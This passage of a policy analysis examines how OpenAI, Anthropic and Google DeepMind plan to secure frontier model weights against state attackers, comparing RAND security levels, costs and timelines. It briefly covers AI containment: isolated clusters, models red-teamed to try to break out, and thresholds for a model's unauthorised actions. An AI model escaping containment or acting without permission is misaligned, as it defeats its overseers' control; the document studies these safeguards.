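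| Stronger refusals, detection of misuse, limited access to cyber capabilities | Described September 1 | Preventing misuse by customers | None for a stolen copy |
| Alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use | Described September 3 | Catching models likely to act without permission | None |

On September 1, OpenAI said that safeguards for a model like Astra had to cover severe cyber harm caused by malicious users or by the model's own unauthorised actions. It did not list theft of the model separately. Someone who stole the model would also be a malicious user, but the safeguards OpenAI described for malicious users were refusals, filters and account monitoring. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that improvement does not protect against someone who has stolen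 the weights.

OpenAI also withholds advanced cyber capabilities from the public version of Astra, although they are present in the weights. A state that wanted them would therefore gain much more from stealing the weights than from buying access. In its posts of August 7, August 18 and September 1, OpenAI did not say whether its security should stop such a state, and it did not refer to RAND's levels.

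OpenAI only briefly mentions the measures that protect the weights directly. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published at release, reports encryption and "enhanced access controls" for Astra's checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. In May, OpenAI had already listed encryption and access controls for unreleased weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new measures added. Encrypting stored weights helps mainly against a thief who gets the files but not the keys. A more capable attacker might take the weights from a machine running the model. Confidential computing, part of RAND's SL4, is meant to make that kind of theft harder.

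Containment also makes theft harder. Network isolation that stops a model from reaching the internet also hinders a remote attacker trying to send out terabytes of weights. OpenAI had recognised in version 2 that someone could use a Critical cyber model to attack OpenAI's own infrastructure, so defending that infrastructure helps with both containment and preventing theft. But sandboxes are much less useful against a bribed employee with legitimate access or hardware tampered with before delivery, and states are among the attackers most able to use such methods.

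OpenAI has good reason to keep the details of its defences secret, and its silence does not show that Astra's weights are poorly protected. It could still have named the class of attacker it was preparing for, as Anthropic did for ASL-3, without helping anyone break in.

### Did OpenAI follow its own instruction to halt?

The answer depends partly on when Astra became Critical under the policy. August 7 is a more sensible date than September 1, when OpenAI made the formal finding. OpenAI had written in May that it sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, and in August it applied its strictest security requirements to Astra for the same reason. If the instruction applied only from September 1, it had almost no effect, because OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient that day.

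Some development continued after that date. OpenAI can argue that its new requirements were the missing specification, and that any task that met them could go ahead. This reading is reasonable because the policy does not require a published document or particular wording. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had a complete Critical standard. On August 18, it was still describing requirements that it had "defined and started implementing", and it did not set out what safeguards for a Critical cyber model had to cover until September 1.

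The policy, or at least the concern behind it, seems to have influenced OpenAI, which delayed work on its most important model and accepted substantial costs. However, some of the pauses began because of the July incident, so the Critical threshold was not the only cause. OpenAI also did not invoke the clause on rivals in its three posts before the release, although other companies were building powerful models.

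In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but it did not. The expectation was not a promise, but it mattered for security because OpenAI settled some of the controls after the model that needed them existed, even though it had known since 2023 that hardening takes time. Engineers can pause a task while they improve a sandbox. If Critical security had meant stopping a state's top-priority operation, a few weeks would probably not have been enough, and the halt would have been far more expensive. The instruction did not set a minimum standard, so it constrained the timing of OpenAI's work more than the strength of its security.

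### The framework that has yet to appear

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026, so version 2's Critical tier cannot yet be compared with a new one. The September account of what safeguards must cover applies only to cyberattacks. The Critical entries for weapons and AI self-improvement in version 2 still contain no standard. The self-improvement gap matters more for protection against states, because fully automated AI research is the capability for which both Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend SL4.

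OpenAI has published parts of what might replace the old text. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their case for safety before they continue any leading reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of unintended model behavior.

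OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes a safety review between each stage, from research to employee use to public release. The company now believes it should train its leading models without live internet access, and it has cut entire research clusters off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

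Cutting off research clusters brings OpenAI closer to meeting one of SL5's most demanding requirements, an isolated network for model weights. OpenAI did this to contain its models, but it should also make remote theft harder. SL5 has other requirements, though, and the models become less isolated as they move from research to everyday use, when OpenAI relies more on their alignment and on other controls.

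Soon afterwards, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that the industry adopt shared capability thresholds. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Altman and Brockman argued that common standards would keep companies that put safety first from falling behind competitors, an argument similar to Anthropic's reason for turning SL4 into an industry-wide recommendation. They suggested that the first threshold focus on how well people can monitor a model's behaviour.

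## What would protection against state attackers cost, and how long would it take?

No costed plan appears to be public for SL4 or SL5, the two levels of RAND's security scale aimed at state attackers. The only published price is "tens of billions" of dollars for a set of SL5 data centres, and its author does not explain the figure. Estimates of how long the work would take range from two to five years, and almost all of them concern SL5. Buildings, chips and vetted staff take the longest to put in place, so a company has to start on them well before it has a model that a state would make a top-priority target.

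### What RAND judged feasible

Most later claims about feasibility go back to RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. In its description of the levels and its conclusions, RAND gives no price for any level and no number of years. It says only that some of the work for SL5 "may require years", including severe limits on access to weights, a new approach to building data centres, and heavy investment in testing and redundancy.

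"Not possible" meant that nobody could buy what SL5 needs. RAND left out measures that depended on novel research or might prove infeasible, but engineers still had to develop several of the measures it included. This was because RAND believed that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. For example, it recommended an AI version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores secret keys and does cryptography with them internally. RAND thought companies needed more development work of this kind before they could serve a model to customers at SL5.

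RAND did not call SL4 impossible, which suggests that a company could reach it with existing or nearly finished technology. But SL4 would be disruptive, requiring "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it. At the most critical points, a company has to build its security assumptions into specialised hardware instead of trusting software or general-purpose hardware, which may change how it sets up its data centres. Confidential computing, one of the main SL4 measures, was not ready for production in mid-2024, but RAND considered it feasible in the near term and its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important.

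Nobody seems to have published a cost or schedule for SL4, the level that Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend. The estimates for SL5 are at best an upper limit for SL4.

### Five years and a third of the budget

Two of the most specific figures come from a February 2024 talk by Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In the published version, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he said RAND's work suggested that some of the research and development for SL5 might take up to five years. He also guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's or AI division's total budget.

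Neither figure is well supported. When Ladish spoke, RAND had released only a ten-page interim report, and the conclusion of its final report says "years" without giving a number. He said he did not know enough to judge whether five years was right and would love it to be wrong. That figure also covers only part of the development work and excludes construction and hiring.

He gave no breakdown of the budget figure and described it as not very well calibrated. For comparison, Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to occupy 5–10% of its employees. Shares of staff and budget measure different things, but a steep rise between the levels would fit RAND's observation that cost and effort increase significantly with each level.

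Ladish was more specific than RAND about why a company would need government help. Companies normally test their defences by hiring professionals to attack them. But states have better attackers than the best private testers, and they can do things that would be illegal for a private firm, such as placing spies among the staff. Governments can also screen employees in ways that hiring laws forbid companies from doing, and can post armed guards at data centres. He did not want governments to take over the work entirely, because they have been hacked too and most of the best defensive engineers work for technology companies.

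### A national programme and its price

Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's report, proposed a national sprint towards SL5 in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. He wants the United States to develop the tools for SL5 before it needs them, so that the government or the companies can use them quickly if AI becomes important enough to national security. The White House's National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the work over two to three years.

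| Area | Main tasks | Bodies responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit AI companies' code, rewrite insecure parts, prove mathematically that key programs behave as intended | The National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber defence agency CISA, and the military research agency DARPA |
| Hardware | Share the government's anti-tamper technology, develop secure components, trace supply chains | CISA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the National Science Foundation, DARPA, the Department of Commerce |
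| Staff | Design background checks, set rules for access to weights | CISA, CAISI, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Buildings | Study feasibility, run pilot sites, build full-scale data centres | CAISI and the Departments of Defense and Energy, later with Homeland Security and Commerce |
| Continuing operations | Attack AI systems every quarter as a test, share intelligence on threats | The NSA, Cyber Command, the CIA and other intelligence agencies |

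Of the five areas, Nevo estimates a cost only for the full-scale data centres, which he says would require "tens of billions in funding". The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it runs the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

Nevo's price must be rough, because he named it before anyone had done the feasibility study that would support it. That study, the first step he proposes, would work out the construction requirements and whether existing buildings could be converted. Small pilot sites would follow. They could run finished models but not train large ones from scratch, and could house a model in an emergency if it turned out after training to need protection. Full-scale construction would begin only once the pilots had succeeded. Nevo gave no completion date for the data centres, so his two to three years should not be read as the time needed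 to finish them.

The sum, "tens of billions" of dollars, is large but not out of proportion to what the industry spends. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, was planning capital spending of $195–205 billion for 2026, according to a July report by SiliconANGLE. Tom's Hardware put the combined plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for the same year at about $725 billion, before some of those companies raised their plans. "Tens of billions" could mean from $20 billion to $90 billion, which is between 3% and 12% of the combined figure, or between 10% and 45% of Alphabet's. The cost would also be spread over several years of construction.

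These percentages probably overstate the cost of security itself. An SL5 data centre also does the work of an ordinary one, and Nevo does not say how much of the money would pay for chips and power that a company would buy anyway. None of these sources estimates the extra cost of making a data centre secure, which a company would need to know to make a decision.

### The option of SL5 within three years

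The SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025, is trying to shorten the wait by having companies do the slow preparation in advance. They would not have to work under SL5 conditions in the meantime, but a company that later decided it needed SL5 could switch the measures on within months. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said the aim was to make this option available to US companies within three years, and preferably sooner.

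*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives 2028 or 2029 as the target and says a company should be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to. The SL5 Task Force's web page gives three to six months, and the Institute for Security and Technology's staff profile, *Lisa Thiergart*, gives one to three months. None of these sources gives reasoning for its interval. The intervals are goals the group set for itself, so they are weak evidence of how long the work will take.

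Thiergart's own view of the schedule was more pessimistic than the mission statement. In *Security*, she argued that the infrastructure needed to be in place within one to two years and that the effort was "probably about three years late". The SL5 Task Force writes on its web page that, without a change of course, AI will likely automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

The schedule also depends on where companies start. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. Fifteen months later, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced beginning on SL4. If both were right, the typical company had climbed less than one level in that time. But these are informed outsiders' impressions, and no company has published an audit that would confirm them.

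The group is now making prototypes of SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies, according to MATS's *Guy*, a profile on the website of a research training programme. Another page, MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, mentions work on "cost-optimized" designs, which might eventually produce the missing price.

### What has to start years ahead

RAND generally advises a company to finish one security level before investing in the next. It makes an exception for a company that must climb several levels within a few years. Such a company should start on the advanced measures that it cannot rush while it works on the basics.

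Thiergart and colleagues wrote the first version of their standard as a list of such measures, working with security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. They thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, though this does not imply endorsement. The draft adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The June 4, 2026 revision, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, contains 43 controls in ten families and concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce. SL5 needs many other controls, but a company can start on those later.

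Control PE-19(1) shows why buildings come first. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and leaves traces on its power lines, and an attacker outside the walls can use both to learn what the equipment is processing. The control requires radio shielding and separate power conditioning in the Red Zones, the secure areas that hold every system connected to SL5-protected information.

To meet it, a company first has to decide whether to protect only weights and encryption keys or also guard against sabotage and the theft of research ideas, because that choice determines which government rules for secure buildings apply. It then chooses a site and layout with room for fences and controlled areas around the core. The walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier, normally without windows, and the pipes and cables for power, cooling and fire suppression must pass through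 without breaking it.

Thiergart and colleagues want builders to include the shielding in the original construction as far as practicable. A company that left it until after installing its chips would have to rebuild the walls around a working data centre or find another building. The requirement also applies to offices, so researchers who want to connect to the SL5 network from San Francisco need a Red Zone there.

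For hardware, the critical control is SA-4, which covers purchasing contracts. It requires a company to order AI chips with a list of security features built in:

- a protected identity that lets a chip prove what it is and which software it is running;
- memory that the chip can close off from the computer that hosts it;
- encryption of everything that passes between chips;
- protection against physical tampering, and checks that only approved code runs.

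The deadline is tapeout, when a chip's designers send the finished design to the factory, because nobody can add a missing circuit afterwards. A buyer therefore has to agree its requirements with the chip maker while the architecture can still change, and write into the contract a right to test samples before accepting delivery. Final design, manufacturing, testing and installation follow. Thiergart and colleagues say the features take years to develop and that a company cannot influence a chip maker's plans retroactively.

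Current products fall short of SL5. In NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on the host's main processor, which an attacker may already control under SL5's assumptions, and commercial security designs are not meant to stop physical attacks. Such chips may still help a company reach SL4, since RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for confidential computing only "when available". The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* leaves unresolved whether suitable chips will arrive in time for SL5.

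The workforce control PS-3 covers background checks. A company assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, based on how close the job comes to the weights and critical infrastructure. All staff then complete a detailed disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the two highest levels, investigators also interview the employee and people who know them. The company must repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

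A secure building is of little use until enough staff have passed vetting. Only staff vetted to the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. A site that runs day and night therefore needs enough of these staff to fill several shifts and cover holidays and resignations before it can open. The company also has to set up a programme to monitor them and negotiate contracts that restrict where they can work after they leave.

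Spending more may not speed up the last part. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough against a top-priority state operation, since a company lacks information that a government has. The remedy might be classified contracts, an agreement to share information, or a new law. But in *Security*, Thiergart called the government's ordinary clearance system too slow for the AI industry, whose technical staff includes a very high proportion of non-US citizens it cannot replace.

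### What SL5 would cost researchers

The standard would change daily work most for people who handle the weights directly. Their systems sit in Weight Enclaves, which are isolated parts of an SL5 network that has no outside connection. Nobody can write and run code interactively inside an enclave. All code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs there, so researchers would have to wait to try ideas that they can now try in minutes. The standard also bans wireless devices, cameras and video calls throughout the Red Zones.

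A hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave is the last defence against theft, but it also restricts legitimate use of the model. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the company wants stealing them over this connection to take at least a year. Dividing two terabytes by the 31.5 million seconds in a year gives a limit of about 63 kilobytes per second, or roughly 10,000 words of plain text per second. That is enough for a few hundred people reading answers, but a thousand AI agents each sending out ten words a second would use all of it, and SL5 is meant for companies that run large numbers of AI researchers.

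Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to work within such a limit. The company could delete the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or release only a plan for an experiment and have a less capable model carry it out elsewhere. They would also let AI systems run quick experiments in confined areas of the wider SL5 network, where code does not need full human review.

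Training a model across several sites would be harder because each enclave has to stay within a single facility, and any transfer above the limit must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make distributed training infeasible. They give one example of a workaround, carrying updates between sites once a day, but call it speculative. They list the problem as an open question and invite others to show that long-distance connections could be made safe enough.

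Nobody has estimated what percentage of research time these restrictions would take away. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would interfere most with productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought restricting access that much was unnecessary or unworkable. They were just as divided over limits on the rate of output. Some thought a company could impose them without much effect on legitimate use, and others expected severe harm. RAND thought better software and hardware for handling weights would make the trade-off between security and productivity much less painful.

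Thiergart also warned in *Security* that separating information as strictly as secret government programmes typically do would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and asked whether a company at SL5 could keep running models for customers. If it could not, the lost revenue might exceed the cost of the buildings.

The companies have published very little that would narrow the range. OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% extra computing covers only monitoring its models, and Anthropic has not released figures from its tests of isolated environments.

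Most of these costs begin only when a company activates SL5. Nevo argues in his IFP essay that developing the option does not in itself slow AI progress. That is largely right for shielded walls and better chips, but the engineers who prepare the option cannot do other work at the same time.

### Counting back from March 2028

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, as it wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). This makes a useful test date, because Thiergart and colleagues describe a company close to fully automating AI research as a primary use case for SL5. If OpenAI wanted SL5 in place by then, the published intervals would give these starting dates:

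| Interval | Where it comes from | Latest start | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | Ladish, who attributed it to RAND | March 2023 | Some of the research and development for SL5 |
| Three years | The Task Force's aim, in *Security* | March 2025 | Creating the option of SL5 |
| Six months | Thiergart and colleagues | September 2027 | Activating SL5 after all the preparation |

The first date is six months before Anthropic published the earliest of the three companies' scaling policies. The second is the month the Task Force began. Thiergart announced the three-year aim in May 2025, so meeting it exactly would produce the option in May 2028, two months late and still needing to be activated. The later target of 2028 or 2029 allows even more delay. If the government could finish everything in Nevo's two to three years, the latest start would fall between March 2025 and March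 2026.

Only the September 2027 date is still ahead. A company could wait until then to decide only if it already had the shielded buildings, the right chips and the vetted staff. Otherwise, it would still need years of preparation after deciding. A company that began from nothing in January 2027 would have 14 months until March 2028, less than any published preparation time.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to isolate some of their systems. Neither has said whether it has ordered chips built to SL5 requirements or is building to the government's rules for secure facilities, the two steps on which a company that starts late cannot catch up quickly.

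OpenAI may miss the goal on which this calculation depends, and its automated researcher might fall short of the full automation for which Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend SL4. SL4 should also take less time than SL5. But Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. To have SL5 ready by then, a company with everything else in place would have had to begin the six-month activation in the summer of 2026.

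## Do the companies' reasons for waiting hold up?

The companies' reasons are fairly good grounds for not promising to protect model weights from state attackers by a certain date, but much weaker grounds for leaving a standard unwritten or putting off work that takes years. A company can publish a description of SL4 without promising to reach it. It can also privately order better chips or plan a shielded building.

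Anthropic has explained its decision more fully than the other companies. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, gives the most detailed defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which sets out his personal views.

### Are the highest levels out of reach without government?

In February 2026, Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would cross the thresholds associated with ASL-4 within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed programmes by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or limiting the use of models so severely that it would have a similar effect. He cited RAND's finding that SL5 is "currently not possible" when discussing weights that had become a top target of the best-resourced states. Anthropic cited the same finding when it announced the rewrite.

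Past thefts support his pessimism. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish gave the example of the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on its designs and other intellectual property, but China stole many of the plans, partly by breaking into less secure companies in the supply chain. Chinese state hackers also took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office. The government had strong reasons to protect the information in both cases.

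But RAND's finding concerns SL5, and Anthropic recommends SL4. RAND (2024) described SL4 as costly rather than impossible, and mentioned help from the national security community only for SL5. Much of the SL4 list is strict but ordinary management: strong random passwords, a short list of approved software, background checks on investors, and repeated attempts by the company's own testers to steal the weights. It also includes FedRAMP High, an existing government standard. Other items are harder, such as auditing the code in all hardware and using specialised hardware for every external connection. In 2024, Ladish thought commercial incentives might get some companies to SL4 but not SL5.

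The two levels are easy to confuse. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* reports that some experts think nobody can currently use commercial products and best practices to defend internet-connected systems against nation states. RAND said much the same, but about SL5. Without that context, a reader might conclude that a company can do nothing to defend against states.

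There are better arguments for deferring SL4. It might be expensive and still fail, because a model that automates research could attract a top-priority operation, which SL4 is not meant to stop. Karnofsky's objection is also partly that a company might be able to reach SL4 but not within two years, and nobody has published a schedule that would show whether it could. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that protecting research ideas, which is harder than protecting weights, might require government support at SL4 as well as SL5.

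RAND's finding justifies a company in refusing to promise that it will reach SL5 alone, but not in deferring SL4. RAND's levels are cumulative, so an SL5 system includes every control from the levels below, and a company that later needs SL5 will not have wasted its work on SL4.

If SL5 does require government help, a company has a reason to ask early and be specific, because officials cannot easily arrange vetting or share protective technology until they know what the company needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that might eventually need the top levels to plan the slow items now, even if full implementation is years away.

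### Are future threats too uncertain to specify measures?

When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it said it could not yet specify in great detail which safeguards future models would need. Karnofsky's account of ASL-3 shows how a standard can go wrong. The company concentrated on a few security measures, especially limits on outgoing data, and he worries that it neglected duller improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard was meant to stop sophisticated employees with authorised access. He thinks people who have to meet a requirement they find unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose.

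Much of the uncertainty, though, is about what models will be able to do rather than how they might be stolen. Nobody knew in 2023 what a model would be able to do in 2027, but a company doesn't need to know how well its model will design a virus to know that its data centre gives off radio signals. A state that wants the weights can also use familiar methods such as bribing an employee, tampering with a delivery or exploiting an unknown software flaw. RAND included a method of attack only if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

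AI may also change the attackers. Nevo warns in an essay for IFP that AI models will increasingly make attackers with few resources more capable. Astra's success in finding unknown flaws in a well-defended browser suggests how this could happen. If criminal groups gain abilities that only states used to have, a standard based on today's attackers will be too weak. RAND also called AI-specific defences immature and expected its recommendations about them to change rapidly.

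These are good reasons to put a date on a specification and revise it regularly, as RAND intended for its own benchmarks, but they don't justify having none. Going without one also has a drawback. Karnofsky recalls that preparations for ASL-4 lacked the urgency and focus of the work on ASL-3, and that the goals felt "daunting and abstract". Anthropic seemed able either to gamble on measures that were unlikely to work or to improve security gradually and hope that it would not have to meet the requirement soon. A written standard would have made the goals less abstract, though no less daunting.

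### Does one company's security matter if others stay exposed?

An attacker who wants a dangerous capability needs only one copy of a model that has it, and can steal that copy from whichever company guards its model worst. This is part of the collective action problem that Anthropic gives as its main reason for the rewrite, and Google DeepMind makes a similar argument. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference the attacker's choice of company can make.

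Suppose three companies hold equivalent models, and each has an independent 50% chance of having its weights stolen. The chance that none is stolen is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chance that at least one is stolen is 87.5%. Suppose also that better security would cut a company's own risk to 10%.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance that at least one model is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody upgrades | 1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) | 87.5% |
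| One company upgrades | 1 − (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5) | 77.5% |
| Two companies upgrade | 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5) | 59.5% |
| All three upgrade | 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) | 27.1% |
| Only one company has the capability, and it upgrades | 1 − 0.9 | 10%, down from 50% |

The first company to upgrade removes 10 percentage points of risk, the second removes 18 and the third removes more than 32, though the upgrade may cost each of them the same. This is a strong argument for making a promise conditional on what competitors do. But if only one company has the capability, its upgrade alone removes 40 points.

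In practice, one company upgrading alone might achieve even less than 10 points. A state that fails against one company can move its people to the next, and a tool that works against one may work against all of them. If an open-weight model, which anyone can download, matches the three companies' models, the state can also get the capability for free, however good the companies' security is.

The calculation also leaves out some benefits of acting first. It counts one theft the same as three, although three thieves with the model are probably worse than one. It also omits any influence the first company has on its competitors. Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting one.

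Karnofsky has observed that governments are more willing to require what developers already do than what nobody does. If the first upgrade persuaded one competitor to follow, the two upgrades together would cut the risk by 28 points. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### How close are the competitors?

This argument's strength depends on how many developers have equivalent models, whether open-weight models match them, and how long a lead lasts. In September 2026, the leading companies' models were close in general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 points on an index that combines several tests, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026). Three weeks later, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points.

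The best open-weight models were somewhat behind. Xiaomi put its MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46.3 on the same index, ahead of two other open-weight models at 45 and 44 (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026). These scores don't show how many months behind the open-weight models were. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, most of the leading publicly known Chinese models are fully open-weight.

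An overall score can also hide a large lead in one ability. In July, the ARC Prize Foundation gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Six weeks later, it gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in its standard setup (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

The companies' own warnings give a rough idea of the gap in dangerous abilities. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. About two months later, Google DeepMind could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching its own cyber threshold. The two thresholds differ, so this is weak evidence about the size of the lead. Companies also have unreleased models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, whose abilities outsiders learn about late or not at all.

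A lead also shrinks because reproducing a capability takes less computing power over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power a language model needs to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model two years later would take an eighth of the computing power. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that controls which raise the cost of acquiring a capability therefore delay its acquisition only for a limited time. He would use the delay to build defences and to control the other things a person needs to cause harm with the capability. Protecting weights delays acquisition in much the same way.

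On this evidence, the collective action argument is fairly strong for capabilities that several companies already have. It is much weaker for the first model that can automate AI research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend SL4 for that capability, and neither has reported a model that has it. The first company to build one might be the only company with such a model for weeks or months, and its own security would matter most during that time.

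A lead of that length is too short to build SL4 from scratch. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only while the company believes it is well ahead. If Anthropic hasn't already done the slow work, it could use up its lead waiting for better security and then be free to continue without that security.

### Would strict security hand the lead to less careful developers?

Karnofsky does not think a responsible company should slow down when others won't. He believes some companies not far behind would see an opportunity, and that the pause would probably help them raise money and recruit. He also argues that a proposal for everyone to slow down is more credible from the company that is winning. If he is right, a company that fell behind because of its security measures would have less influence over how others develop AI.

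A theft can also give away the lead, and much faster, because a less careful developer that steals the weights does not have to catch up through its own research. Ladish expects the kind of people who would steal a model to be less careful with it. Attempts to take the companies' secrets have already happened. The Cipher Brief mentions a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed design details, and a former Google employee whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets.

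A company therefore has to compare the time it loses to security with the time it might lose to theft. Suppose a theft would wipe out its six-month lead, and the risks are the same invented ones as before. Without an upgrade, it has a 50% chance of keeping the six months, so its expected lead is three months. With an upgrade that delays it by two months, it has a 90% chance of keeping a four-month lead, so its expected lead is 3.6 months. The upgrade stops being worthwhile once the delay exceeds about 2.7 months.

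On these numbers, Karnofsky is right that pausing for years would be a bad trade, but a modest delay would protect the lead. Whether the companies' reasons hold up depends on how much SL4 would slow research, and no company has published that figure. OpenAI's experience in 2026 is slightly encouraging, because Astra tied for first place in September despite that summer's pauses. This shows that a leading company can stay competitive through a short interruption, but not how much permanent restrictions would slow it down. Preparing for stricter security should also slow research much less than working under it.

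Critics suspect that the companies' explanations are incomplete. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls repeatedly telling Anthropic staff that the company could not achieve security against state-backed hackers and would change its standard before having to meet it. Staff reportedly replied that Anthropic was on track. The company did change the standard, but this does not show that those employees were insincere.

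Karnofsky says he already thought it was unachievable to make weights safe from states if powerful AI arrived very soon, but still considered it useful to start with an agreement that such security was desirable. thezvi points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made its original commitments, so his recollections are weak evidence of what the company believed in 2023.

Commercial pressure is one of the openly stated reasons for waiting. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic should balance reducing risk against its business needs, because a company that gave those needs almost no weight would not stay competitive. His post does not establish how much of the decision came from concern about less careful developers and how much from concern about revenue. Both concerns are reasons for the same choice, so the choice does not show which mattered more.

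### Does published detail help attackers?

A company has good reason to keep its network layout and alarm settings secret. RAND accepts that companies have information they cannot responsibly share, and its SL4 list includes restricting sensitive details of how the weights are protected.

But a standard can be useful without containing such details. RAND published its full lists of attacks and defences, with exact figures in places. At SL3, for example, it suggested letting at most 20 people copy the weights and at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. An attacker learns very little from this about any particular company. A company could publish a future standard at the same level of detail without revealing which parts it has already put in place. It would have to be more careful with dates, because an attacker could use them to work out how long a gap will stay open.

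Too much secrecy has its own risks. RAND warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own company. An independent reviewer could check that view without revealing anything to attackers. Under Anthropic's policy, when a Risk Report goes to external review, the company withholds from the reviewers only what the law or its legal rights require, and the reviewers publish their findings without disclosing confidential material. A reviewer could likewise confirm that a company had reached a security level without describing how.

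When Anthropic explained why it had left ASL-4 largely undefined, it said that it was difficult to choose the right safeguards for models several generations away. It did not mention secrecy, which is a better explanation for how little the companies reveal about the defences they already have.

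## Are the deferred standards commitments or aspirations?

The deferred standards are mostly aspirations. Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend SL4 but do not unconditionally promise to reach it. OpenAI has made a firmer promise to stop if it lacks Critical safeguards, but it has mostly not decided what those safeguards are. Laws in Europe and California also require companies to protect model weights, but they do not name states as attackers or set a level of protection.

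### Five tests of a commitment

If a company has made a commitment, other people should be able to work out later whether it kept it. For a security standard, that requires the company to specify what the standard contains, state what triggers it, set a deadline, accept some consequence for missing the deadline, and let outsiders check.

The table applies these tests to each company's current tier for its most dangerous models. For contrast, it also includes the lower tier that each company has described most fully.

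| Tier | Content | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence of missing it | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, SL4 (version 3.4) | "Roughly" SL4, depending on the attackers | Stated | None | Delay, but only in two situations | Some |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 protections (version 3.4) | Mostly specified | Stated | In force since May 2025 | Disclosure | Some |
| Google DeepMind, SL4 (version 3.1) | Principles and possible measures | Stated | Before continuing past the threshold | An implied stop, unless the company judges its security adequate | Very few |
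| Google DeepMind, SL2+ (version 3.1) | Principles and more detailed examples | Stated | Before continuing past the threshold | The same as for SL4 | Very few |
| OpenAI, Critical (version 2) | Unspecified, except in outline for cyberattacks | Stated | Before further development | A halt | Very few |
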